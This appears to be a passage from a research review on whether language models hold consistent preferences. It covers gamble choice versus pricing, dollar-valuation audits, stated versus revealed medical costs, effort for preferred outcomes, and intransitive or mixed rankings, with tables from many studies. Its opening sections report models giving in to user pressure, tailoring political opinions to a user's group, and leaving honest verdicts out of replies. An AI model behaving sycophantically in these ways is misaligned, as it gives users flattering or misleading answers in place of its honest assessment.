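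The effect of model size varies between studies. De Marez and colleagues cite some in which larger models resisted pressure better, some with no clear relation to size, and one in which larger Llama 2 assistants were easier to influence. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in on 18.0 percent of questions, compared with 13.0 percent for GPT-4.1. The paper attributes the difference to a ceiling effect, because GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept claims that pressure could add little.

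### Is adapting to the user inconsistent?

The argument for calling it inconsistent is that the teacher and the shop owner both asked what the model thinks of the same tax, and nothing about either of them changes what the tax would do. If the answers differ, at least one user has received an opinion that the model would have contradicted for somebody else, and neither can tell. The model's answer to one user also doesn't predict its answer to the next, and preference consistency is useful because it allows such predictions.

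People often want advice that fits their values and tastes. De Marez and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable, so agreement on subjective matters isn't always a fault. If the shop owner asks which policy he would prefer, the answer depends on his views. What a user says can also be evidence. A resident's account of how a tax affected her town gives the model a reason to reconsider, and a model that never changed its answer would be consistent but would ignore such evidence.

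Both arguments are right about different questions. A model should give both users the same answer to "What do you think?" unless one of them adds something relevant, but its answer to "What would suit me?" should depend on the user. The original test uses the first question, so it is fair to count different answers as inconsistent. Studies of whether models respond to good reasons are less reassuring. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that on factual questions, models responded differently to pressure toward better answers than to pressure toward worse ones, but on moral questions they didn't.

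Tact is harder to classify. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that when models judged a person's conduct wrong in a separate evaluation, they often left that judgment out of their reply to the person. The models may not have changed their views, but users who wanted an honest verdict didn't get one.

The other is tailoring answers to the user's group. A model that gives the shop owner a conservative answer because he calls himself conservative may be serving him, but it can also misjudge his views. When Fu and colleagues combined a "Committed Conservatives" profile with a left-leaning statement from the same user, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B moved to the right by almost 7 points. The three scoring models agreed less on these combined prompts, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. But a model isn't responding to the user if it overrides what he has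 said with assumptions about his group.

A sycophantic model can also look perfectly consistent in studies such as that of Mazeika and colleagues, whose standard questions don't describe a user. It may rank a carbon tax above abolishing the death penalty every time on those questions, with no preference cycles, and still reverse the order for the shop owner. If it follows each user's views faithfully, its ranking for each user will also be stable. To find the contradiction, researchers would have to repeat the whole set of choices with different users and compare the rankings.

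## Does a preference survive a change in the form of the answer?

Even when the user stays the same, a model's preferences often change with the form of the answer. A model may choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, or state priorities that don't match its decisions. Leading models from 2026 do this too, so a model that makes consistent forced choices may still be inconsistent across answer formats. But almost all of this evidence shows only how consistent particular models are. None of the researchers measured agreement between formats across a range of model sizes, so their results can't show whether agreement improves, stays the same or gets worse as models grow.

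### Choosing and pricing

The price a person puts on a gamble also implies whether they should choose it over a sure payment. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a sure payment of 14 and an even chance of winning 30. A person who values the gamble at more than 14 should take it, and a person who values it at less should take the sure payment.

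People often break this rule. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had 261 male undergraduates choose one bet from each pair and later price each bet separately. Each pair had a safer bet and a long shot with a larger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the same safe bet three times:

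| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | The student's three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 to win 400 points | 1 in 36 to lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 to win 1,600 points | 25 in 36 to lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, so either choice is reasonable, but the student's prices contradict his choice. If he bought the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred and sold that for 400, he would lose 150 points and own neither bet.

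Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people set a price. People start from the amount they could win and lower it for the risk, so a large prize pulls the price up, whereas they have no such starting point when they choose between bets. The student's prices fit this account, since he valued the safe bet at its full prize and lowered the long shot's 1,600 points by too little. In a follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

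### The same test on four language models

In 2026 a researcher ran a similar experiment, with a preregistered design, on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The results come from a forum post based on an unfinished preprint, so they deserve more caution than those of a reviewed paper.

The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the model answered three separate questions, one asking which gamble it preferred and one for each gamble, asking what selling price it would put on it. The researcher asked every question ten times for each combination of three wordings and two reasoning settings, making 25,920 calls across the four models. Each call started a new conversation, so no answer could influence another.

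Let c be the share of answers that choose the safe bet, and v the probability that the safe bet has the higher price, with ties counting as half. If the researcher pairs choices and prices at random, they disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers the human pattern, in which the model chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. The second covers the opposite. Suppose a model chooses the safe bet 80 percent of the time. The long shot has the higher price in 60 percent of comparisons, the safe bet in 30 percent, and the remaining 10 percent are ties. Then v is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the inconsistency rate is

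0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59

Random answers would also produce a high rate of disagreement, so the researcher calculated the lowest rate that the two shares allow. In the example, the safe bet has the higher price only 35 percent of the time, so however the answers are paired, at least 80 − 35 = 45 percent of the pairs conflict.

| Imaginary model | Chooses the safe bet | Prices the safe bet higher | Inconsistency rate | Minimum disagreement |
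|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one ranking | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The example above | 80% | 35% | 59% | 45% |
| Always reverses | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At the lowest reasoning settings, with probabilities written as decimals, the four models averaged 48.4 percent. The models weren't answering at random, although random answers would give almost exactly the same rate. The human pattern accounted for 38.9 points and the opposite pattern for only 9.5, whereas random answers would split evenly between the two. The minimum disagreement was 34.2 percent. With ten answers per question, random answers would produce a minimum of about 17 percent, so chance explains at most half of the observed minimum.

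The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight pairs in which probability and prize favored the same gamble, so they could compare gambles and price them sensibly when one was plainly better. They contradicted themselves more often when probability favored one gamble and prize favored the other.

The models may weigh prizes more heavily when they set prices, as people seem to. They may also have learned the pattern from the many texts that describe these experiments. The researcher acknowledges that the study can't separate the two explanations. A test with unfamiliar kinds of gambles would help distinguish them.

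The experiment included one model from each of four companies and no smaller versions, so it didn't test the effect of size or capability. All four models were less inconsistent at their highest reasoning settings, though inconsistency was still common.

### Prices inferred from choices

Researchers can also estimate a price from a model's choices, without asking for one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens and colleagues had language models choose between hotel rooms with different features and prices, and fitted a random utility model to the choices. Suppose a view raises a room's fitted score by 0.6 points and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.02 points. The view is then worth 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = $30.

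This is one of the few studies of prices that compare larger and smaller models. The fitted scores usually explained more of the larger models' choices, and the resulting prices mostly made economic sense. Smaller models often favored a room because of where it appeared in the question, or made choices that the scores could barely explain. Some larger models also failed in certain scenarios, and rewording the questions changed the estimated prices a lot.

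The better fit supports a rise in consistency with size, but only within one format. Part of the better fit may come from firmer choices. If a model's scores were 0.3 for the view and 0.01 for each dollar, the view would still be worth $30. But the model would follow those values less reliably, so the scores would explain fewer of its choices.

### Two ways to ask for dollars

An August 2026 audit by Ford and colleagues found large disagreements even when both questions asked for an answer in dollars. This suggests that comparing choices with prices does not fully explain the problem.

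The audit compares the most a person would pay for each item (an item query) with the change in the second price that would make the person indifferent between two offers (an offer-pair query). If U(x) and U(y) are the values of two hotel rooms in dollars, and p and q are their listed prices, a consistent model's answer to the offer-pair query should average

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a model's answers put the most a traveler would pay at $250 for a plain room and $400 for a better one, and the listed prices are $150 and $220. The plain room is $100 below the traveler's limit and the better one is $180 below, so the better room could cost $80 more before the traveler stopped preferring it. If the model's answers average $30 when it is asked for that amount directly, the two formats give results $50 apart.

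Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's priorities for each, giving nine audit groups per model. They asked 300 questions 15 times each and looked for the set of dollar values that best fit all the average answers in a group. They could assign any value to each flight, apartment or room, so a failure to fit the answers can't be blamed on wrong assumptions about what makes a good hotel.

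They then simulated the errors that chance alone would produce if one set of values were correct. For all six models, they rejected the joint hypothesis that a single set of values fits each of the nine groups. Five models failed in every group, while Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The errors below are percentages of the average listed price:

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Groups that failed (of 9) | Comparisons with opposite preferred offers (of 48) |
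|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 4 | 1 |

The last column counts the clear cases in which a model favored different offers under the two kinds of query. For Claude Opus 4.8, that happened in one comparison out of eight, so a booking program built on it could recommend a different flight depending on how its designer worded the question. Smaller disagreements were much more common. The two formats gave different dollar amounts, beyond what chance would explain, in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons.

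Qwen's low number of failed groups doesn't make it the most consistent model. On the apartment questions for a renter who cared mainly about rent, Qwen's error was $67, and chance would produce one at least that large 38 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's error was $35, but chance would almost never produce one that large. Qwen's answers must have varied much more from call to call, which made its contradictions harder to detect. The researchers also ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off and left the other models at their default settings.

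The dollar errors don't give a clear ranking either. The three proprietary models had the smallest errors on hotels, which would fit the idea that capability helps. But on flights, GPT-OSS 120B did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude had the most reversals. Ford and colleagues didn't test for a trend, and six models from five companies wouldn't be enough to establish one.

Hotels produced the largest errors partly because of the study design. The fit had 19 free values for 38 average answers about flights, but only three for 23 answers about hotels, so it could account for less of the disagreement in the hotel answers. The hotel prices also ran from $100 to $1,000 a night, even for a room with half a star. The formula gives every dollar the same weight, but a traveler on a budget may mind an increase from $900 to $1,000 more than one from $100 to $200. Some of the disagreement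 on hotels could therefore reflect reasonable preferences about price.

This objection is weaker against another of the audit's tests, which uses only offer-pair queries. If moving from flight A to flight B is worth $20, and from B to C $30, then moving from A to C should be worth $50. Depending on the model, between 6 and 69 percent of these sums differed from the direct answer by more than chance would explain, though the differences rarely reversed the preferred offer.

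The average error grew when one change was divided into more steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, it rose from 8.3 percent of the price with two steps to 36.2 percent with sixteen. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 5.8 to 11.6 percent. This may be because small errors add up. A model that overstates each small improvement by $2 would be off by $32 after sixteen steps. This check used only four series of changes, so the exact growth is uncertain.

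Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell which answer format is closer to what a traveler wants, or whether the models contradict themselves more than a traveler would.

### Short answers and long ones

Most studies of preferences record a single letter as the model's answer, although people who ask a model about a dilemma usually get several paragraphs. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that models express in these two formats and found only a weak correlation.

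For the short answers, the researchers used 1,360 everyday dilemmas from an existing dataset, which lists the values behind each possible action. In one, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. The dataset links disclosure to honesty and courage, among other values, and silence to privacy and independence. A single choice can't show which of these values mattered, so they used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team video games. Each action is treated as a team of values, and the ratings of the values behind the chosen action go up. A value that keeps winning alongside different teammates ends up with a high rating.

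For the long answers, the researchers asked the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the dilemma, starting with its most important values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and the researchers scored each value by how early it appeared on average. They compared these scores with the TrueSkill ratings across 301 values.

The long answers didn't always agree with one another either. The order of values in a model's five-argument answers matched the order in its ten- or twenty-argument answers less well than those two matched each other. Agreement was even lower on 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation. The models seem to have steadier priorities about friends and family than about politics, but the political scores are noisier because the dilemmas outnumbered the political questions by more than twenty to one.

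Noise also limits how well short and long answers can agree. If the scores in each format correlated at 0.5 with a repeat of themselves, the two formats would correlate at about 0.5 even if they expressed identical preferences. This matters most for OLMo 7B, whose ranking of values changed so much between repeated long answers that it could hardly have matched the ranking from its short answers closely.

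The long format also tests how well a model follows instructions. A model that puts familiar or practical points first, despite being told to rank its arguments by value, will look inconsistent whatever its priorities are. Larger models usually follow such instructions better, so they might well do better here. But the five model families Nair and Wang tested all lie between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show whether size matters.

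In a comparison of base models with assistants, post-training modestly improved the match between short and long answers but had mixed effects on the match between long answers of different lengths. This seems to conflict with Moore and colleagues, who found base models more consistent across related questions. The measures, however, treat weak preferences in opposite ways. A model that barely favors one answer scores well on the Jensen-Shannon divergence because its probabilities hardly move, but has a poor correlation because its ratings are mostly noise. If post-training makes models favor their answers more strongly, it could produce both results without making their values any more or less coherent.

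### What models say they value and what they decide

Asking a model to describe its own priorities would be the easiest way to learn them if the description were accurate. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared such descriptions with the models' medical decisions and found that the two often didn't match.

The model reads about a patient and estimates the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses the illness, rules it out or defers the decision. Yamin and colleagues then fit three costs to the decisions: those of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. They also ask the model to state these costs.

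Suppose a model says that a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 5 and deferring 1, and that it gives a patient a 30 percent chance of being ill. The expected costs are

- diagnosing the illness: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- ruling it out: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5
- deferring: 1

By its own account, the model should diagnose the illness. If it defers instead, its decision implies that deferring costs it less than 0.7.

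The table shows how many decisions each set of costs predicted correctly, averaged over heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Still, at minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs did worse than guessing among the three options, which would be right a third of the time. But when stated for a particular patient, Llama 4 Scout's costs predicted 60.4 percent of its decisions, almost as many as its fitted costs did.

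A model can score high in the last column without having well-ordered preferences. Several models deferred almost every time on some problems, and always deferring is perfectly consistent with a very low cost of deferring. On the diabetes problem, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6 percent with the fitted costs and zero with the costs it stated, probably because it gave nearly every patient the same answer. If that problem is excluded, its lead over the high reasoning setting shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.9.

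The priorities inferred from the models' decisions also changed with the question, though the decisions were fairly orderly under each version. When the researchers added each model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt, GPT-5 at high reasoning scored 100 percent for consistency. But it and the other models now acted as if deferring were worse than before, even though the estimate gave them no new information about the patient.

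Yamin and colleagues didn't test the effect of model size. Their two GPT-5 configurations differ only in reasoning, and the other two models come from different companies. Wang and colleagues avoided self-reports by having each model carry out the tasks it chose.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A model that reliably ranks a carbon tax above abolishing the death penalty might write a better essay when a good essay would bring about the tax. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) and found no such effect.

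They began with the fitted scales of values that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. The table breaks this figure down by model and topic:

| Model | Religions | Animals | Countries | Policies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.6% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
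| GLM-5.1 | 98.3% | 95.9% | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.7% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.3% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Mean | 98.6% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 94.4% |

Numbers may have made some of these choices easier to predict. Apart from the policies, each outcome combines a group with a count, such as 1,000 people from a certain country or 60 giant pandas saved from death. A model that prefers to save more lives will be predictable on many pairs, however it ranks the groups. The policies have no counts, and choices between them were on average the hardest to predict.

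The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated text from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own scale and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models, which couldn't see the promised outcomes, judged which text was better.

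Across 8,400 such pairs, the judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, not counting ties. The uncertainty range is 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the true effect is small if it exists. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. Larger differences in value didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

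The null result would be uninformative if the models were already doing their best or if the judges couldn't recognize better work. Zhou and Ackerman tested both possibilities by adding an appeal to work hard. The judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8 percent of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with the judges preferring those texts 61.2 percent of the time.

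The models did react to some promises. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work over work from a competition with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time, so the models probably didn't simply ignore the sponsor. This result may reflect safety training more than preferences, though, because the researchers picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

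Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of goals that drive a model's behavior elsewhere. That is fair for the situations they tested, but the missing effect could have other explanations. Developers train assistants to do good work for any user, and this training could override a preference that would otherwise influence effort. The models may also have discounted the sponsor because it was imaginary.

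The study didn't test for a trend with size or capability, and it left out the most advanced models because of their cost. Qwen3.5 9B behaved like the larger models in both parts: its ranking was predictable but had no visible influence on its work.

The result also does not contradict the models' ranking, which is the kind of inconsistency that matters for the other formats. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The models would have contradicted their ranking if they had done better work for the outcomes they ranked lower, and the judges found no sign of that.

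## Are the contradictions that remain only noise?

The remaining contradictions are probably not only noise. The evidence for this is strong, because researchers have found contradictions that random variation around a single ranking can't produce. If noise, the simplest explanation, were the only cause, more decisive models would contradict themselves less, because a model that follows one ranking more firmly has fewer preference cycles. But a model that switches between several rankings may keep contradicting itself even as it gets larger. The cause of the contradictions is much less clear, and the few comparisons of smaller and larger models have conflicting results.

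### How consistent rankings can produce a cycle

Suppose a model has three rankings of the same policies and uses each one for a third of its answers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | Carbon tax | Abolishing the death penalty | Free community college |
| Ranking 2 | Abolishing the death penalty | Free community college | Carbon tax |
| Ranking 3 | Free community college | Carbon tax | Abolishing the death penalty |

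The carbon tax beats abolition under rankings 1 and 3, abolition beats community college under rankings 1 and 2, and community college beats the carbon tax under rankings 2 and 3. Each option beats the next in two of the three rankings, so the majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking is consistent. The same thing can happen when people vote, as the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

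Repeating each question reduces the contradictions that come from noise but increases those that come from having several rankings. If a model has a single noisy ranking, taking the majority of 20 answers instead of one removes most of its cycles. The model with three rankings shows a cycle a third of the time with one answer per pair, but about 82 percent of the time with the majority of 20, if a coin flip settles ties.

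Firmer choices don't remove this model's cycle either. If 70 percent of its answers follow the ranking it is using at the time, each option beats the next one in the cycle in 57 percent of comparisons. If all of its answers do, the figure rises to 67 percent. The cycle disappears only when the model uses one of the rankings for more than half of its answers.

Mixtures of rankings can't explain every cycle, however. A consistent ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a three-option cycle, so the three win rates in a mixture can add up to at most 200 percent. If each option beats the next 90 percent of the time, the win rates add up to 270 percent, and the cycle must have another cause.

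### A stricter test than looking for cycles

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X beats Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A model with one noisy ranking satisfies this rule if the noise is the same for every option, because the gap between X and Z is at least as large as the gap between X and Y or between Y and Z.

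Suppose the carbon tax beats abolition 80 percent of the time and abolition beats community college 70 percent of the time. The tax should then beat community college at least 80 percent of the time. If it wins only 60 percent of the time, the deficit is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The preferences still don't form a cycle, because the tax wins more often than it loses.

People break this rule too. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a review by Rieskamp and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity. It found little evidence that they violate the weak form, which requires only that the tax be chosen over community college at least half the time.

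A single ranking can also break the strong rule if some options have more noise than others, which the scale used by Mazeika and colleagues allows. Suppose the tax, abolition and community college have average values of 2, 1 and 0 and σ values of 0.8, 0.6 and 3. The tax then beats abolition 84 percent of the time, abolition beats community college 63 percent, and the tax beats community college 74 percent. The deficit is 0.10, although the model has only one ranking. But unequal noise on this scale can't push the last rate below both of the others, so it can't explain the 60 percent in the earlier example or a true cycle.

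### Testing seven open models

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. In one task, the model chose the funnier of two jokes, and in another, it chose which person a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks had correct answers. In those, the model chose the American city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs.

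The researchers showed the models every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, two of which assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian. They labeled the options with randomly chosen letters. They then calculated the average deficit for each model and task and compared it with the deficits in 1,000 simulated sets of choices, in which win rates depended only on the distance between two items in a single ranking.

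The actual deficits were larger than chance could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. The simulations used the same noise for every item, so unequal noise could account for some of the excess, but it doesn't explain the cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

To check whether different prompts or orders caused the result, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt and each order. The excess remained every time, so it didn't come only from mixing prompts. This check is weaker against position bias, because even with a fixed order an item comes first in some pairs and second in others. A bias toward the first option then raises some of the item's win rates and lowers others, which can create a deficit. The main test is less affected by this bias because it combines both orders in equal numbers.

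### How many rankings does a model have?

Chawla and colleagues argue that language models learn from millions of writers with incompatible values, and so contain several consistent rankings. In their mixture model, the language model first draws ranking k with probability π(k). It then picks at random with probability α(k), and otherwise follows that ranking's scores, θ. The probability that it picks x over y is

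P(x over y) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^−(θ(k, x) − θ(k, y))) ]

where the sum runs over up to five rankings. The researchers summarize the result as an effective number of rankings, which takes account of how often the model uses each one. Two rankings used equally count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as only 1.38.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
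|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |

*The fit converged poorly, so the number is less reliable.

Gemma and Qwen are the only families with two models, and their trends differ. From the smaller Gemma to the larger one, the number of rankings falls from 1.93 to 1.00 on moral dilemmas but rises from 1.00 to 3.12 on jokes. Qwen's number falls from 1.88 to 1.00 on jokes and hardly changes on moral dilemmas, though one of its two figures for moral dilemmas comes from a fit that converged poorly. The larger model in each family is also from a newer generation, so even a clear trend couldn't be attributed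 to size alone.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that Gemma 4 31B succeeded at alignment where the smaller, older Gemma didn't, in line with earlier findings that alignment improves with size. One pair of models is weak evidence for this, especially as Qwen shows no such change.

The size of the deficits gives a different picture. The figures below are the median excess over the simulations, with prompt and order held fixed:

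| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Jokes | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| City populations | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.0002 |

The excess falls in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Qwen on moral dilemmas, where the excess more than doubles, even though its excess on city populations almost disappears. Better knowledge can remove contradictions about which city is larger without settling whom a car should hit. Position bias could also be responsible, since it has more influence when a model has no firm answer.

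The two tables also show that the number of rankings is a poor measure of inconsistency. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B has more rankings than Gemma 3 12B but a smaller excess. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, so multiple rankings can't explain why its excess is larger than a single ranking with equal noise would produce.

### Are the extra rankings real?

The best evidence for several rankings is that they help predict choices. When Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, a mixture of rankings did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

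But a mixture can predict well without describing what happens inside the model. The researchers fitted it to answers from all four prompts together, so some rankings could be specific to particular prompts. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the figures of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.86 for OLMo are less reliable.

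A more direct test would be to ask the model for several comparisons in one reply. If the model samples one ranking per reply and uses it throughout, choices within a reply should agree with one another more than choices from separate replies.

On the factual tasks, the extra rankings look like confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, forty-first in its main ranking and third in two others, which together account for 41 percent of its answers. Chawla and colleagues attribute OLMo 3 7B's single ranking of half-lives to a lack of knowledge. A model with one ranking may therefore have a firm view or almost no view.

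The researchers also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas and found an effective number of 2.57 rankings. The main ranking, with a weight of 59 percent, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. These answers came from many people, so the figure describes disagreement among them and doesn't show that a typical person switches between rankings. A single model with a similar number, however, may give two users opposite advice.

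### One rule can also produce cycles

A model can contradict itself without noise and without several rankings. Suppose it compares gambles by their prizes when the chances of winning are close, and by their chances when they are far apart. The psychologist Amos Tversky found this pattern in people in 1969, using gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
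| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

The model picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, because in each pair the larger prize outweighs a slightly lower chance of winning. But it picks E over A, because the difference in chances between those two outweighs A's larger prize.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave such gambles to 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the probabilities of each choice over both presentation orders. Of 6,000 triads, 330 were cycles, and 222 of those went in the direction Tversky found. Pure noise should produce about as many in each direction. The triads overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 330 independent cycles would be, but 14 of the 20 models had more cycles in Tversky's direction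 than in the other.

The number of cycles had no consistent relation to size or instruction tuning. In the Llama 2 base models, it rose from 5 in 300 triads at 7 billion parameters to 28 at 13 billion and 32 at 70 billion, but other model families didn't show this trend. The Llama 2 results fit inverse scaling, though they may not mean that the smallest model had better-ordered preferences. Choosing by the prize alone never produces a cycle on these gambles, while weighing both features can.

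The effect of instruction tuning depended on the test. Instruction-tuned models passed the weak form of transitivity in an average of 24.4 of 30 conditions, compared with 19.9 for base models. Base models did better on a test of whether a mixture of rankings could produce the win rates, with 28.5 passes against 24.9. Song and colleagues point out that higher temperatures push choices toward a coin flip, and that such choices satisfy the mixture test automatically. Base models may have passed more often for the same reason.

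### Ranking moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) removed sampling noise by reading the probabilities that a model gave to the answers "1" and "2" instead of collecting repeated answers. If those probabilities contradict one another, random sampling can't be the reason.

Their questions describe violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats violates physical care, and an American ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans violates loyalty. Each question pairs two violations, and the model has to choose which is morally worse.

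The researchers sorted the violations into six blocks by how severe people had rated them, with one violation of each principle per block. Each block has 21 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders, which gives 12 sets of choices per model. All five models ran with reasoning off.

Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to each set. The weak utility model requires the choices to follow one ranking at least half the time in every pair. The high certainty model raises this to 90 percent. The general random utility model requires some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings to produce the 21 probabilities.

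| Model | Weak utility (sets of 12) | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The models' choices are far from random. They form a ranking 60 percent of the time here, while picking a winner at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time.

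The low number in the last column is weaker evidence against the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues propose than it appears, because the mixture test is very strict for firm choices. If a model prefers X to Y and Y to Z with 99 percent probability each, it must prefer X to Z with at least 98 percent probability to pass. A model that prefers X to Z with 95 percent probability fails, although hardly anyone would call its choices contradictory.

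### The effect of presentation order

The more serious problem appeared when Wasson and colleagues swapped the two violations in every pair. The model's ranking or its pattern of contradictions changed in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six blocks. DeepSeek had one unchanged block, and the other models had none.

In two of the four unchanged cases, the model had the same cycle both times. Only GPT-5.2 produced the same complete ranking in both orders, and it did so in two blocks.

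However, the count of 26 includes small and large changes alike. GPT-5.2's rankings imply that it changed only 4 of 105 choices in the five blocks where it had a ranking in both orders. In the most severe block, Grok changed 20 of 21, so its choices there depended almost entirely on position.

Grok still passed the weak utility test in both orders. A model that always answers "A" can pass this test when the pairs list the options in a fixed sequence, so some of the 36 successes may come from position bias rather than from an ordering of moral principles.

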